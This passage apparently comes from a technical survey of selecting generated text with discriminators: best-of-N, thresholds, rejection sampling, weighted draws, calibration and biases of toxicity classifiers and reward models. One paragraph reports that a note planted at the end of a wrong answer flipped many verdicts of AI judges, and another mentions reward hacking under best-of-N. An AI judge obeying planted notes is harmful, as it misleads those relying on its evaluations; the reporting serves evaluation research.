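| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 93.1% | 91.2% |
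| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| DReX-Max with a checklist | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| DReX-Max with a reference answer | 91.0% | 89.1% |

In the checklist version, DReX-Max answered yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it was complete. In the last row, GPT-5.6 first solved each problem with reasoning, and DReX-Max only checked whether a response agreed with that solution. With Jev, this cost $0.0051 per prompt, compared with $0.0827 when GPT-5.6 judged all 16 answers itself. But the result depends mostly on GPT-5.6's solution. Someone who only wants a solution could use that one, so the method makes more sense for grading many answers than for finding one.

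### Why a threshold needs more than the right order

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but threshold filtering compares each score with a fixed number, so the scores' actual values matter too. A discriminator is calibrated if 90% of the texts it scores at 0.9 have the attribute, 60% of those it scores at 0.6, and so on.

Zhuang and colleagues checked Jev against human relevance grades for 2,786 pairs of queries and passages. Of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. Someone who set a threshold of 0.9 to keep errors below 10% would have let in more than three times as many. They then applied a standard correction, Platt scaling:

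p′ = σ( a × log( p / (1 − p) ) + b ), with a > 0

The number a stretches or squeezes the scores, and b moves them all up or down. Fitting both to 2,257 labelled pairs from an earlier year reduced the average gap between predicted and observed rates from 0.21 to 0.10. The chance that Jev scored a random relevant passage above a random irrelevant one stayed at 0.861, because the formula never changes the order of the scores.

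With a = 0.5 and b = −1, the correction changes the four noodle-bar scores from earlier from 0.97, 0.55, 0.31 and 0.22 to 0.68, 0.29, 0.20 and 0.16. Best-of-N returns the sentence about the broth either way. A threshold of 0.9 accepts that sentence before the correction but rejects all four afterwards.

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no vendor can supply a score that is calibrated for every customer, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Suppose a sentiment classifier is calibrated on reviews of which half are positive. A score of 0.9 is then nine times as common among positive reviews as among negative ones. If the classifier is used on a generator that writes a positive text only one time in ten, the odds before reading are 1 to 9, and a score of 0.9 multiplies them by 9. The text therefore has only a 50% probability of being positive, assuming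 that positive texts look alike in both collections. The base rate, here the share of texts that are positive, also differs between prompts, so a cut-off that works for restaurant reviews may be far too lenient for obituaries.

The measurements of Jev support Molas. Subramanian measured an average calibration gap of 0.019 when Jev chose between two answers, smaller than for any generative judge in the test. On the search passages, the gap was 0.21. The versions of Jev differed slightly, but the change of task more likely explains the larger gap. Duan and colleagues also report that decision models can often identify the most likely outcome while greatly overstating its probability. When Zhuang and colleagues applied their correction to four other collections, it made Jev's probabilities less accurate on two of them.

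A developer who has labels for the right kind of text can set a useful threshold even on an uncalibrated score. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's output when its confidence passed a cut-off and otherwise used GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this method sent 31% of the pairs to GPT-6 and was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the cost. They found that about 100 local labels were enough to choose a cut-off if they allowed for sampling error, which reduced the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

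Ranking suffers when a discriminator returns its extreme values too often. If five candidates in a pool all score 1.00, for example, their order is arbitrary. Jev scored 1,006 of the 2,786 search pairs at exactly 0 or 1, and 158 of those scores were wrong.

### From human comments to generated text

Toxicity classifiers learn from online comments. Welbl and colleagues point out that scoring a language model's output is outside both the training domain and the intended use of these classifiers. A classifier only has to learn cues that separate the texts in its training set. If insults in forum comments usually contain certain words, recognizing those words is enough for a low loss. Generated text can contain those words without being insulting, or be insulting without containing them, more often than the comments did.

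The usual toxicity test can make the scores even less reliable because it stops each continuation after 20 tokens, which may cut a harmless longer word down to "ass". The automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings when continuations were longer. Cobbe and colleagues avoided much of the mismatch by training their verifier on the generator's own solutions, which a program could label by checking their final numbers. To do the same for toxicity, people would have to read and label the samples.

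### A toxicity filter and its errors

Welbl and colleagues used a generator with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. Their method was threshold filtering, with best-of-4 as a fallback. For each continuation, it drew up to K = 4 samples and returned the first one with a BERT toxicity score below 0.01. If none passed, it returned the sample with the lowest score.

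The external classifier was Perspective API. Welbl and colleagues generated 25 continuations per prompt and counted how often at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5. They ran the same test on Plug and Play steering and on a generator trained only on the 22% of C4 documents with the lowest toxicity scores:

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged generator | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
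| Plug and Play steering | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Strictly filtered training data | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Filtering of samples | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Filtered training data and samples | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Filtering four samples thus worked better than retraining on heavily filtered data. The remaining 0.31 also sounds worse than it is, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. A 1.5% chance of toxicity per continuation would produce the same figure.

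At least three annotators then rated each of 300 texts per method. They confirmed that the methods reduced toxicity, but they disagreed sharply with Perspective API about the texts it scored above 0.75, and the disagreement grew as the intervention got stronger. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that Perspective API marked as likely toxic were false alarms.

The base rate explains much of this. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 2% of harmless ones. If 20% of all texts are toxic, 92% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only 0.5% are toxic, that share drops to 18% with the same classifier. A developer who keeps lowering the automatic score at that point is mostly removing harmless text.

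The false alarms were also concentrated on particular subjects. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the generator trained on strictly filtered data. Dialect had a similar effect. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, Perspective API detected toxic continuations more often for tweets in African-American English than for those in white-aligned English (0.72 versus 0.59), but human raters gave the two sets nearly the same average toxicity (0.11 and 0.10).

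### Filtered training data and filtered samples

Welbl and colleagues also tested whether detoxification makes a generator worse at modeling text about or by marginalized groups. They measured the loss on such text, and their clear evidence comes from training the generator on filtered data. The unchanged generator had almost the same loss on sentences about female and male actors (3.414 and 3.412), but after this training the loss rose more on the sentences about women. Among the ethnic groups, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before the training and the largest increase after it. The loss also rose more for tweets in African-American English, which were already harder to predict.

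For filtering at test time, the same measurement showed almost nothing. The loss increased by between 0.09 and 0.13 in every group. But Welbl and colleagues prove that this measure could hardly have shown a problem even if there was one. Suppose a filter lets every text through with a probability of at least ε, however much it penalizes the text. The filtered probability q(x) is then at least ε × p(x), so for a text of n tokens

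increase in loss per token ≤ −(1/n) log ε

With ε = 0.01 and n = 100, the increase in loss can't exceed 0.046, so a filter could discard 99% of the texts that mention actresses and barely change the loss. A small loss gap therefore doesn't show that a filter is fair, and checking fairness requires reading the texts it lets through.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, one of which drew 10 samples and returned the least toxic. The prompts were the first halves of 50 tweets in African-American English and 50 in white-aligned English. Crowd workers compared each detoxified continuation with one from the unchanged model and judged which was more on topic, more fluent and closer in style. All four methods did worse on the African-American English prompts, with the largest drop in staying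 on topic. In one example, the tweet describes confronting a man who had disrespected a woman, and the filtered continuation is about being in heaven.

Xu and colleagues' best-known numbers do not apply to ranking. With Plug and Play steering, for instance, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on tweets that mention minority identities. Filtering does not change the generator's probabilities, so Xu and colleagues left it out of that comparison. The evidence against ranking comes from the crowd workers' judgements of 100 prompts, a small but direct test.

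They trace the problem to the labels. Many raters don't know African-American English and mistake ordinary expressions for insults. Many toxic comments are also attacks on minorities, so words like "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in texts labelled toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the words as signs of toxicity, so from a pool of ten continuations it favours those that sound least like the prompt. Applying a classifier trained on comments to tweets may also have caused some of the loss in quality.

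### Culture, length and style in newer models

Zhang and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in current reward models. Their test has 8,576 questions covering 10 cultures, each with one culturally appropriate answer among four, so random guessing would score 25%. The best language model judge scored 76.5%, and the best reward model that outputs a single number scored 73.0%.

They then edited answers about Arabic, Chinese and Spanish culture. Some edits changed the central cultural fact, while others removed the name of the culture, translated the answer or rephrased it. The best models' scores changed mainly when the fact changed, but weaker models' scores changed more with the surface edits. Such errors also affect selection. When 20 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on cultural tasks, the models that had done better on the test generally picked better answers.

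Length and style can mislead even strong judges. RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a subtly wrong one and includes plainer and more elaborate versions of both. On the full set of 11,943 pairs, Subramanian found that Jev chose correctly 87.6% of the time when the correct answer was the more elaborate one, but only 78.5% when the wrong one was. For pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, accuracy fell from 90.1% to 73.1%. The instructions told every judge not to reward length, formatting or a confident tone. Li and colleagues found that Jev scored 13.5 points lower than GPT-6 on pairs whose wrong answer was more elaborate. Ranking samples with such a model will tend to select longer and more polished texts, whether or not they are better.

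A note addressed to the judge can also change a text's score. Subramanian added one to the end of the wrong answer in each pair. The notes reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts, 23.3% of Jev's and 49.0% of those by Mercury-Decide, another decision model. A generator is unlikely to write such a note by chance, but a user who can influence the text may be able to plant one.

Even without tricks, the scores match human opinion only loosely. On 300 responses that people had rated for helpfulness, the best decision model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the ratings, where 1 would mean that both put the responses in the same order. The generative judges reached 0.43 to 0.44.

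### Better labels and separate evaluators

If biased labels cause the harm, better labels should reduce it, and results from Zhang and colleagues support this. They retrained an existing reward model with 7 billion parameters on preference data that included cultural examples, and its score on their test rose from 54.6% to 75.5%. A model of the same size that also learned to write down cultural criteria before its verdict reached 78.8%, and this kind of training made scores depend less on surface features. Some of the gain may come from familiarity, since Zhang and colleagues made both the test and part of the training data. The new labels corrected the cultural errors they targeted but did little elsewhere, as the retrained model's score on a broader multilingual test rose only from 77.8% to 79.2%.

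Another safeguard is an external classifier, such as Perspective API in the toxicity study. It helps little with errors it shares with the filter, and both classifiers in that study were trained on online comments. The study found the false alarms only because people read the texts. A random sample would have contained very few high-scoring texts from the detoxified generators, so Welbl and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators more of them.

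## Choosing from the pool: highest score, threshold or weighted draw

After the discriminator has scored the texts, the program needs a rule for choosing which one to return. It can return the text with the highest score, return the first one that passes a threshold, or draw one at random, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be chosen. Even with the same generator and discriminator, these rules produce quite different mixes of texts.

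Suppose a generator can finish the noodle-bar sentence in only three ways: with a polite compliment (60% of the time), warm praise (30%) or a rave (10%). A sentiment classifier scores them 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. If the classifier is calibrated, these scores are the chances that a reader will call each sentence positive, and the base rate is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.845.

### Accepting a text with probability p(a | x)

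Bayes' rule gives the ideal target, the distribution p(x | a) of texts that have the attribute. Rejection sampling draws from it exactly:

1. Draw a text x from the generator.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1.
3. If the number is below p(a | x), return x. Otherwise, discard x and go back to step 1.

The proof takes a few lines. A single round draws x and accepts it with probability p(x) p(a | x). Adding this up over all texts gives p(a), the base rate p, so a round ends without a result with probability 1 − p. For x to come out in round k, the first k − 1 rounds must fail and round k must return x. Summing over all k gives

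P(x) = p(x) p(a | x) × [1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = p(x) p(a | x) / p = p(x | a)

Each draw succeeds with probability p, so the procedure needs 1/p draws on average, or 100 for an attribute with a base rate of 1%.

In the example, exact conditioning returns the compliment, the praise and the rave with probabilities 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11, which are close to the generator's own probabilities, and takes 1.2 draws on average. Readers would call 84.9% of the returned sentences positive, up from 84.5%. The gain is small because a sentence that scores 0.8 passes four times out of five, and passing doesn't make it more positive. Exact conditioning is much more useful when the scores are close to 0 or 1, as with a program that checks answers, because then nearly everything it accepts has the attribute.

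### A fixed cut-off

Threshold filtering drops the random number:

1. Draw a text x from the generator.
2. If its score reaches the cut-off, return x. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

Let w be the share of the generator's texts that pass. The rule returns each passing text with probability p(x)/w and never returns the others. Beirami and colleagues, who call this method rewind-and-repeat, show that it takes 1/w draws on average and that the KL divergence of its output from the generator is log(1/w) nats. The divergence has this value because every passing text becomes 1/w times as probable. In the example, a cut-off of 0.85 excludes the compliment, and the praise stays three times as common as the rave (0.75 and 0.25). This takes 2.5 draws on average, and the KL divergence is 0.92 nats.

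The number of draws also gives an estimate of the divergence. If the M-th draw is the first to pass, the estimate is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M = 1. A single estimate is very noisy, but Beirami and colleagues prove that the estimates average to the true divergence.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested how strict a threshold can be before the text suffers. Their generator, a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained further on fan fiction, took three sentences of a story and generated the next, in which no one was supposed to be injured. A classifier scored each proposed sentence for injury, and the program rejected any that scored above the threshold.

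They chose the cut-off by asking raters to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A tie counted as half a win for each, so a score of 50% would mean that raters liked filtered sentences as much as unfiltered ones. They took the strictest cut-off at which they could be confident that the preference for filtered text was above 48%. This was close to 0.2%, so the program discarded a sentence even if the classifier gave it only a 1 in 400 chance of containing an injury.

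At that setting, the basic classifier rejected about 25% of harmless snippets and missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious ones in the main test. In a separate comparison on 5,000 prompts, raters preferred the filtered text 49.3% of the time. Adding adversarial examples to the classifier's training data roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new text that fooled it, without changing its results on ordinary snippets.

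The filter rejected 50–60% of the sentences proposed during sampling, so it used more draws than one would expect from the 25% figure. If a share w of a prompt's samples pass, the prompt needs 1/w draws on average. A sword fight that passes one time in ten needs ten draws, while a tea party may need only one, so most proposed sentences come from the difficult prompts. The program stopped after 100 failed draws and returned nothing, whereas Welbl and colleagues' toxicity filter returned its least toxic sample if none passed.

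Ziegler and colleagues estimate that 2 to 5 in every 100,000 filtered sentences still contained an injury, compared with 2.4% of unfiltered ones. The estimate rests on two or three missed snippets per classifier, so it could easily be off by a factor of two or more. The small loss in quality may also be specific to this task. Most stories can continue in many harmless ways, so plenty remain after the filter rejects a quarter of the continuations. Ziegler and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of writing.

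A threshold suits a safety requirement because the classifier's score doesn't affect the choice among texts that are safe enough. Ranking by the same classifier would always return the sentence that least suggested injury, even if every sentence in the pool was harmless.

### What taking the highest score does

Best-of-N always draws N texts and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random.

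In the example with N = 10, best-of-N returns the compliment only if all ten samples are compliments, which has probability 0.6¹⁰, or 0.006. It returns the rave if at least one sample is a rave, which has probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 0.651. The three sentences therefore have probabilities 0.01, 0.34 and 0.65 under best-of-10, compared with 0.57, 0.32 and 0.11 under exact conditioning. A larger pool widens the gap, and the probability of returning the rave approaches 1 as N grows.

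The same argument works for any generator. Give each text a quantile u, the share of the generator's texts that score no higher. If no two texts tie, the quantile of a random sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The highest of N quantiles is below u only if all N are, which has probability u^N. The derivative of u^N is the density N u^(N−1), so the distribution after selection is

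q(x) = p(x) × N u(x)^(N−1)

Choosing the highest-scoring of N = 10 samples makes a text at the top of the score distribution ten times as probable as in a single draw. A text at the median becomes about one-fiftieth as probable, and only texts above the 77th percentile become more probable.

Exact conditioning multiplies p(x) by p(a | x)/p(a), so it depends on the size of the score, whereas best-of-N uses only its rank. The two rules nearly agree when the discriminator is always right and outputs only 0 or 1. If any samples in the pool score 1, best-of-N returns one of them at random, which is a sample from p(x | a). It fails only when no sample in the pool scores 1.

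The density also gives the KL divergence, the average of log(q/p) over the selected texts:

KL = ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log( N u^(N−1) ) du = log N + (N − 1) ∫₀¹ N u^(N−1) log u du

Integration by parts shows that the last integral is −1/N, so

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.84 for N = 16 and 3.62 for N = 100.

When the same text can come up more than once, the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. In the example, the rave occupies all the quantiles from 0.9 to 1. The density is higher at the top of that range than at the bottom, but the whole range is the same sentence, so the difference doesn't affect which text is selected. Beirami and colleagues prove the bound by showing that replacing the density in such a range with its average can only lower the divergence. They also show that the gap is never more than 2N(N − 1) times the chance that two random samples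 are identical. For best-of-10, the true divergence in the example is 1.24 nats and the bound is 1.40.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds several other measures, including the divergence with the two distributions swapped. That bound is N − 1 − log N, or 6.7 nats for N = 10. It is much larger than in the original direction because the swapped divergence averages over the generator's ordinary texts, and best-of-10 almost never returns the lower-scoring ones.

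The win rate is the chance that the selected text scores higher than a fresh sample. The N candidates and the fresh sample are all equally likely to score highest, so the selected text wins with probability N/(N + 1), or slightly less if ties are possible. For N = 64, that is 98%. But this counts wins by the discriminator's own score. In WebGPT, human judges preferred the best-of-64 answer to a single sample only 68% of the time.

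### The weighted draw

Soft best-of-N softens the choice of the winner. Let r be the discriminator's score, and let λ be a positive number that sets how strongly the rule favours high scores:

1. Draw N texts from the generator.
2. Give each text the weight exp(r/λ).
3. Return one of them at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

With λ close to 0, nearly all the weight goes to the top text and the rule becomes best-of-N. With a very large λ, all the weights are nearly equal and the rule returns an ordinary sample. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that for any fixed λ, the output approaches a definite distribution as N grows:

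q(x) = p(x) exp(r(x)/λ) / Z

Here Z is the generator's average value of exp(r/λ). In a large pool, the N weights add up to about NZ. Each of the N draws is x with probability p(x), and the rule then picks that draw with probability about exp(r(x)/λ)/(NZ). The product of these two probabilities, times N, is p(x)exp(r(x)/λ)/Z. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same target distribution. No other distribution at the same KL divergence from the generator has a higher average score.

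If r is log p(a | x) and λ is 1, the weight is p(a | x) and the limit is p(x | a). A weighted draw can therefore approximate exact conditioning with a fixed number of samples, N. The remaining divergence is at most log(1 + V/N), where V is the variance of the weights divided by the square of their mean. In the noodle-bar example, V is 0.0045, so ten samples are plenty. For a discriminator that gives only 0 or 1, V is (1 − p)/p, where p is the attribute's base rate. At a base rate of 1%, V is 99 and the pool needs well over 100 texts, so a weighted draw still requires many samples when the attribute is rare.

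Rejection sampling can also draw from the limiting distribution exactly. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the probability of accepting a sample with score r as exp((r − r_max)/λ), where r_max is a ceiling on the score. A classifier's score can't exceed 1, but a reward model's score usually has no known ceiling.

The table compares the rules on the three sentences. The weighted draw uses the classifier's score as r, with λ = 0.05. Its row gives the limit and the number of draws that exact rejection sampling would need with a ceiling of 0.95.

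| Rule | Compliment | Praise | Rave | Average score | KL (nats) | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0 | 1 |
| Exact conditioning | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.849 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| Weighted draw, λ = 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.908 | 0.59 | 4.2 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.913 | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.913 | 0.69 | 5 |
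| Best-of-10 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.932 | 1.24 | 10 |

The threshold reaches the same average score as best-of-5 with half the draws, but best-of-5 stays closer to the generator. Beirami and colleagues conclude more generally that best-of-N gives a better trade-off between score and divergence, while the threshold raises the score more for a given amount of computation.

How close best-of-N comes to the best possible trade-off depends on how the scores are spaced. In the noodle-bar example, best-of-10 is almost optimal, with a divergence of 1.24 nats compared with 1.23 for a weighted draw tuned to the same average score. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* uses a less favorable case, with three outputs that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and scores of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Because best-of-N selection depends only on rank, best-of-10 raises the middle output from 20%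 to 54%, although it is hardly better than the worst one. The ideal weighted draw with the same average score gives the middle output a probability of 17% and has a divergence of only 0.76 nats, compared with 1.23 for best-of-10.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* writes the factor N u^(N−1), where u is the quantile of a sample's score, as N exp((N − 1) log u). Best-of-N therefore has the same form as the limit of a weighted draw, with log u in place of the score and λ = 1/(N − 1). Using quantiles instead of scores loses little if only the win rate matters, because the win rate also depends only on quantiles, but it may lose a lot if the size of the score matters.

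A weighted draw also relies less on any single score, which helps when the top score may be wrong. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions per choice. In one noisy setting, a moderate weighting completed 45.8% of tasks safely, compared with 44.5% for picking the highest score, and reduced safety violations from 9.8% to 8.2%. These gains are small, and a very soft weighting lost most of the benefit of selection.

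In creative writing, the randomness can be an advantage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) uses a weighted draw to avoid names such as Elara, which language models give to far too many characters. The model uses verbalized sampling to propose several sets of names and state a probability for each. The program multiplies each probability by exp(−λs), where s measures how overused the names are, and draws one set. A larger λ means stronger selection, but sets that tie for the lowest penalty keep their relative probabilities however large λ gets, so the draw can still vary among them.

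### Adding the generator's log-probability

Plain best-of-N ignores p(x) once the pool is complete. Some systems bring it back by adding a multiple of log p(x) to the score. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, work out what this does in a weighted draw. If the weight is exp(r/λ + (α − 1) log p(x)), the limit is proportional to

p(x)^α exp(r(x)/λ)

With α = 1, this is the ordinary weighted draw. Adding log p(x) to the score once makes α equal to 2, because sampling from the generator already includes a factor of p(x). This has the same effect as lowering the generator's temperature. With α = 0, p(x) cancels out, and a negative α favours texts with low p(x).

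This temperature applies to whole texts, whereas the usual sampling temperature applies to one token at a time. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* illustrates the difference with two possible next tokens. Token A leads to one text with probability 0.4, and token B leads to three texts with probability 0.2 each. With α = 2, the whole-text temperature gives A a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and B a weight of 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours A. The per-token temperature gives A the same weight but raises B's to (3 × 0.2)² = 0.36, which favours B.

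Adding log p(x) to the score can reverse the result if the program always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the noodle-bar example, the products p(x) p(a | x) are 0.48 for the compliment, 0.27 for the praise and 0.095 for the rave. A program that ranks by log p(x) + log p(a | x) therefore returns the compliment whenever the pool contains one, as 99.99% of pools of ten do. The compliment is the most probable sentence under p(x | a), but sampling from p(x | a) would sometimes return the praise or the rave instead.

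The double counting doesn't arise in the same way when the candidates come from a search instead of random sampling. *BEAMR* (Landsman, Chen and Zaidi, 2022) builds a text in short pieces. For each piece, it uses a beam search designed for variety to propose several continuations, then draws one with weight exp(log p(x) + attribute score). Beam search doesn't propose texts in proportion to their probability, so the log p(x) term is needed to favor likelier continuations.

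On neutral prompts, the method raised the share of positive continuations from 50% for plain GPT-2 to 95%, and human raters also found its text more positive. Perplexity fell from 29.0 to 19.6. Much of that drop probably comes from the beam search, which looks for probable text regardless of the attribute.

For properties unrelated to fluency, the generator's log-probability can be a poor guide. In *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, Ramesh and Huang (2026) sampled eight programs per task for six combinations of code generator and test set. In five of the six, choosing the program with the highest average log-probability per token did worse than taking the first sample. The models gave the highest log-probabilities to fluent, plausible code that failed the tests.

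### Hard checks before soft scores

Many requirements don't trade off against each other. A program that won't run is useless, however tidy its code. Ramesh and Huang therefore combine a veto with a ranking:

1. Draw N candidates.
2. Discard every candidate that fails a hard check, such as running without an error.
3. For each survivor, add up the weighted logarithms of its soft scores, such as test results and a language model's opinion of the code.
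4. Return the survivor with the highest total, or nothing if none survived.

Adding the logarithms of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the scores, so one very low score can give a candidate a low total even if it does well on everything else. For each task, a separate language model chooses the soft scores and their weights from the task description. Its input doesn't include the candidates, so it can't adjust the weights to suit one of them.

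The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed on 150 competitive programming problems, with eight candidates each:

| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Coder | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 48.1% | 38.0% |
| Highest log-probability | 46.3% | 37.6% |
| Hard checks, equal weights | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Hard checks, chosen weights | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Visible tests alone | 67.6% | 60.1% |

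Selection helped a great deal, but the differences between equal and chosen weights were within the noise, and equal weights did as well or better in most of the other experiments. Ramesh and Huang found that the surviving samples' soft scores were so close that new weights rarely changed which one was chosen. Here the visible tests worked best alone, since the weaker scores only diluted them.

The combination was more useful when no single score covered the whole requirement. On 25 tasks that required code to be both correct and secure, it beat ranking by any one soft score. Its gain over the first sample ranged from 1 to 12 percentage points across four generators, and was smallest for the generator whose first samples were already good. A 1-point gain on 25 tasks is less than half a task.

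Unlike best-of-N, this rule can return nothing, as it did on 16% of the security tasks for one of the generators, Qwen3-Coder. Ramesh and Huang then gave the generator a list of the failed checks and let it revise its program once, keeping the revision only if it scored higher. Empty results fell to 4%, and the measure of correct and secure code rose from 75% to 85%.

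## Attributes the generator rarely produces

Best-of-N chooses among N samples from the generator, so if none of them has the attribute, even a perfect discriminator can't select one that does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proves that any method that only draws texts from the generator and scores them, including rejection sampling, needs the generator to give good texts enough probability.

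### How many samples a rare attribute needs

With a base rate of p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so a coverage of C requires (1 − p)^N to be at most 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

N ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p)

If each sample independently has a small probability p of showing the attribute, it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance that at least one shows it. This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the number of samples n, since log(1 − p) is close to −p and log 0.05 is close to −3.

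| Base rate | Coverage, N = 10 | Coverage, N = 100 | Coverage, N = 1,000 | N for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 14 |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 2,995 |

*Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider et al., 2024) gives 4 to 128 as the practical range for N, the number of samples ranked. With 128 samples, the chance that at least one has the desired attribute reaches 95% only if the generator produces that attribute at least 2.3% of the time.

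### Several attributes at once, and long texts

The base rate falls quickly as a text has to meet more requirements. Suppose 30% of a generator's restaurant reviews are positive, 20% mention the service and 10% are funny. If these attributes are independent, only 0.6% of the reviews have all three, and a 95% chance of getting at least one such review takes 498 samples, compared with 29 for a review that only has to be funny.

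Multiplying the rates can overestimate how often a sample meets every requirement, because requirements can interfere with each other. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested this on three commercial models by putting instructions in the prompt, the usual way to raise the base rates of several attributes together. Of 231 pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible to satisfy. About 12% of the others failed far more often than the separate failure rates predicted, though the stated 95% interval of 4.6% to 11.6% suggests a slightly lower share. Having a language model rewrite the instructions to improve the prompt helped weak models a lot, but did nothing for strong ones or made them slightly worse.

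The number of requirements alone is a fairly good guide to how hard they are to meet. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) gave ten models up to ten instructions at once, and performance fell steadily as the number of instructions grew. A simple regression on the number of instructions predicted performance on new combinations with an error of about 10%.

Length has a similar effect if the attribute must hold in every sentence. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the formula for a chain of reasoning in which every step must be right, and it applies equally to sentences. If each of m sentences fails independently with probability ε, the whole text succeeds with probability

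p = (1 − ε)^m

If 80% of a generator's sentences are cheerful, and each sentence is independent of the others, it writes 20 cheerful sentences in a row only 1.2% of the time. A 95% chance of getting at least one such text requires 259 samples. For 40 sentences, it requires about 22,500. Real texts probably require fewer samples, since a review that starts cheerfully tends to continue that way.

Selecting one sentence at a time requires generating much less text. With four candidates for each of the 20 sentences, there is a 97% chance that every set includes a cheerful one. The generator writes 80 sentences in all, compared with 5,180 for 259 complete reviews. But the discriminator then has to judge unfinished texts, and a good next sentence may take the review in an awkward direction.

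### Ranking and steering GPT-2

Dathathri and colleagues compared ranking with their Plug and Play method, which steers the generator's internal state during generation. They tested four variants of the 345-million-parameter GPT-2: the unchanged model, ranking, steering, and steering followed by ranking. The variants without ranking produced one sample at a time. All four drew each token from the ten most probable.

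The topic-control test used seven topics defined by word lists, with 420 texts per variant generated from 20 neutral openings, such as "In summary" and "The issue focused on". The sentiment test used a single-layer classifier trained on film reviews, with 45 positive and 45 negative texts per variant generated from 15 openings, such as "The potato". In both tests, the program discarded repetitive samples before ranking, based on the average of their Dist-1, Dist-2 and Dist-3 scores.

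Annotators saw the variants' texts in pairs and judged whether one, both or neither had the attribute. They also rated fluency from 1 to 5. Perplexity was calculated with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2.

| Task and variant | Has the attribute | Perplexity | Dist-1 | Dist-2 | Dist-3 | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic, unchanged | 11.1% | 39.9 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 3.60 |
| Topic, ranking | 15.8% | 38.4 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.68 |
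| Topic, steering | 46.9% | 43.6 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 3.39 |
| Topic, both | 51.7% | 44.0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 3.52 |
| Sentiment, unchanged | 19.3% | 42.1 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 3.54 |
| Sentiment, ranking | 41.5% | 44.6 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 3.65 |
| Sentiment, steering | 39.6% | 41.8 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 2.79 |
| Sentiment, both | 73.7% | 46.6 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 3.29 |

(The paper's running text swaps the figures for the unchanged model and ranking on topics, but its results for the separate topics agree with the table.)

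On topics, ranking added 4.7 percentage points and steering added 35.8. On sentiment, ranking did slightly better than steering and did not reduce fluency, which steering lowered from 3.54 to 2.79. Results from the external sentiment classifier were similar, with smaller gaps: 62.2% for ranking, 64.4% for steering and 78.8% for both.

### Does the base rate explain the difference?

Dathathri and colleagues attribute the better result on sentiment to its base rate. They argue that a random sample is fairly likely to be negative, so there are more suitable samples to choose from. The results for the separate attributes can be used to check this explanation.

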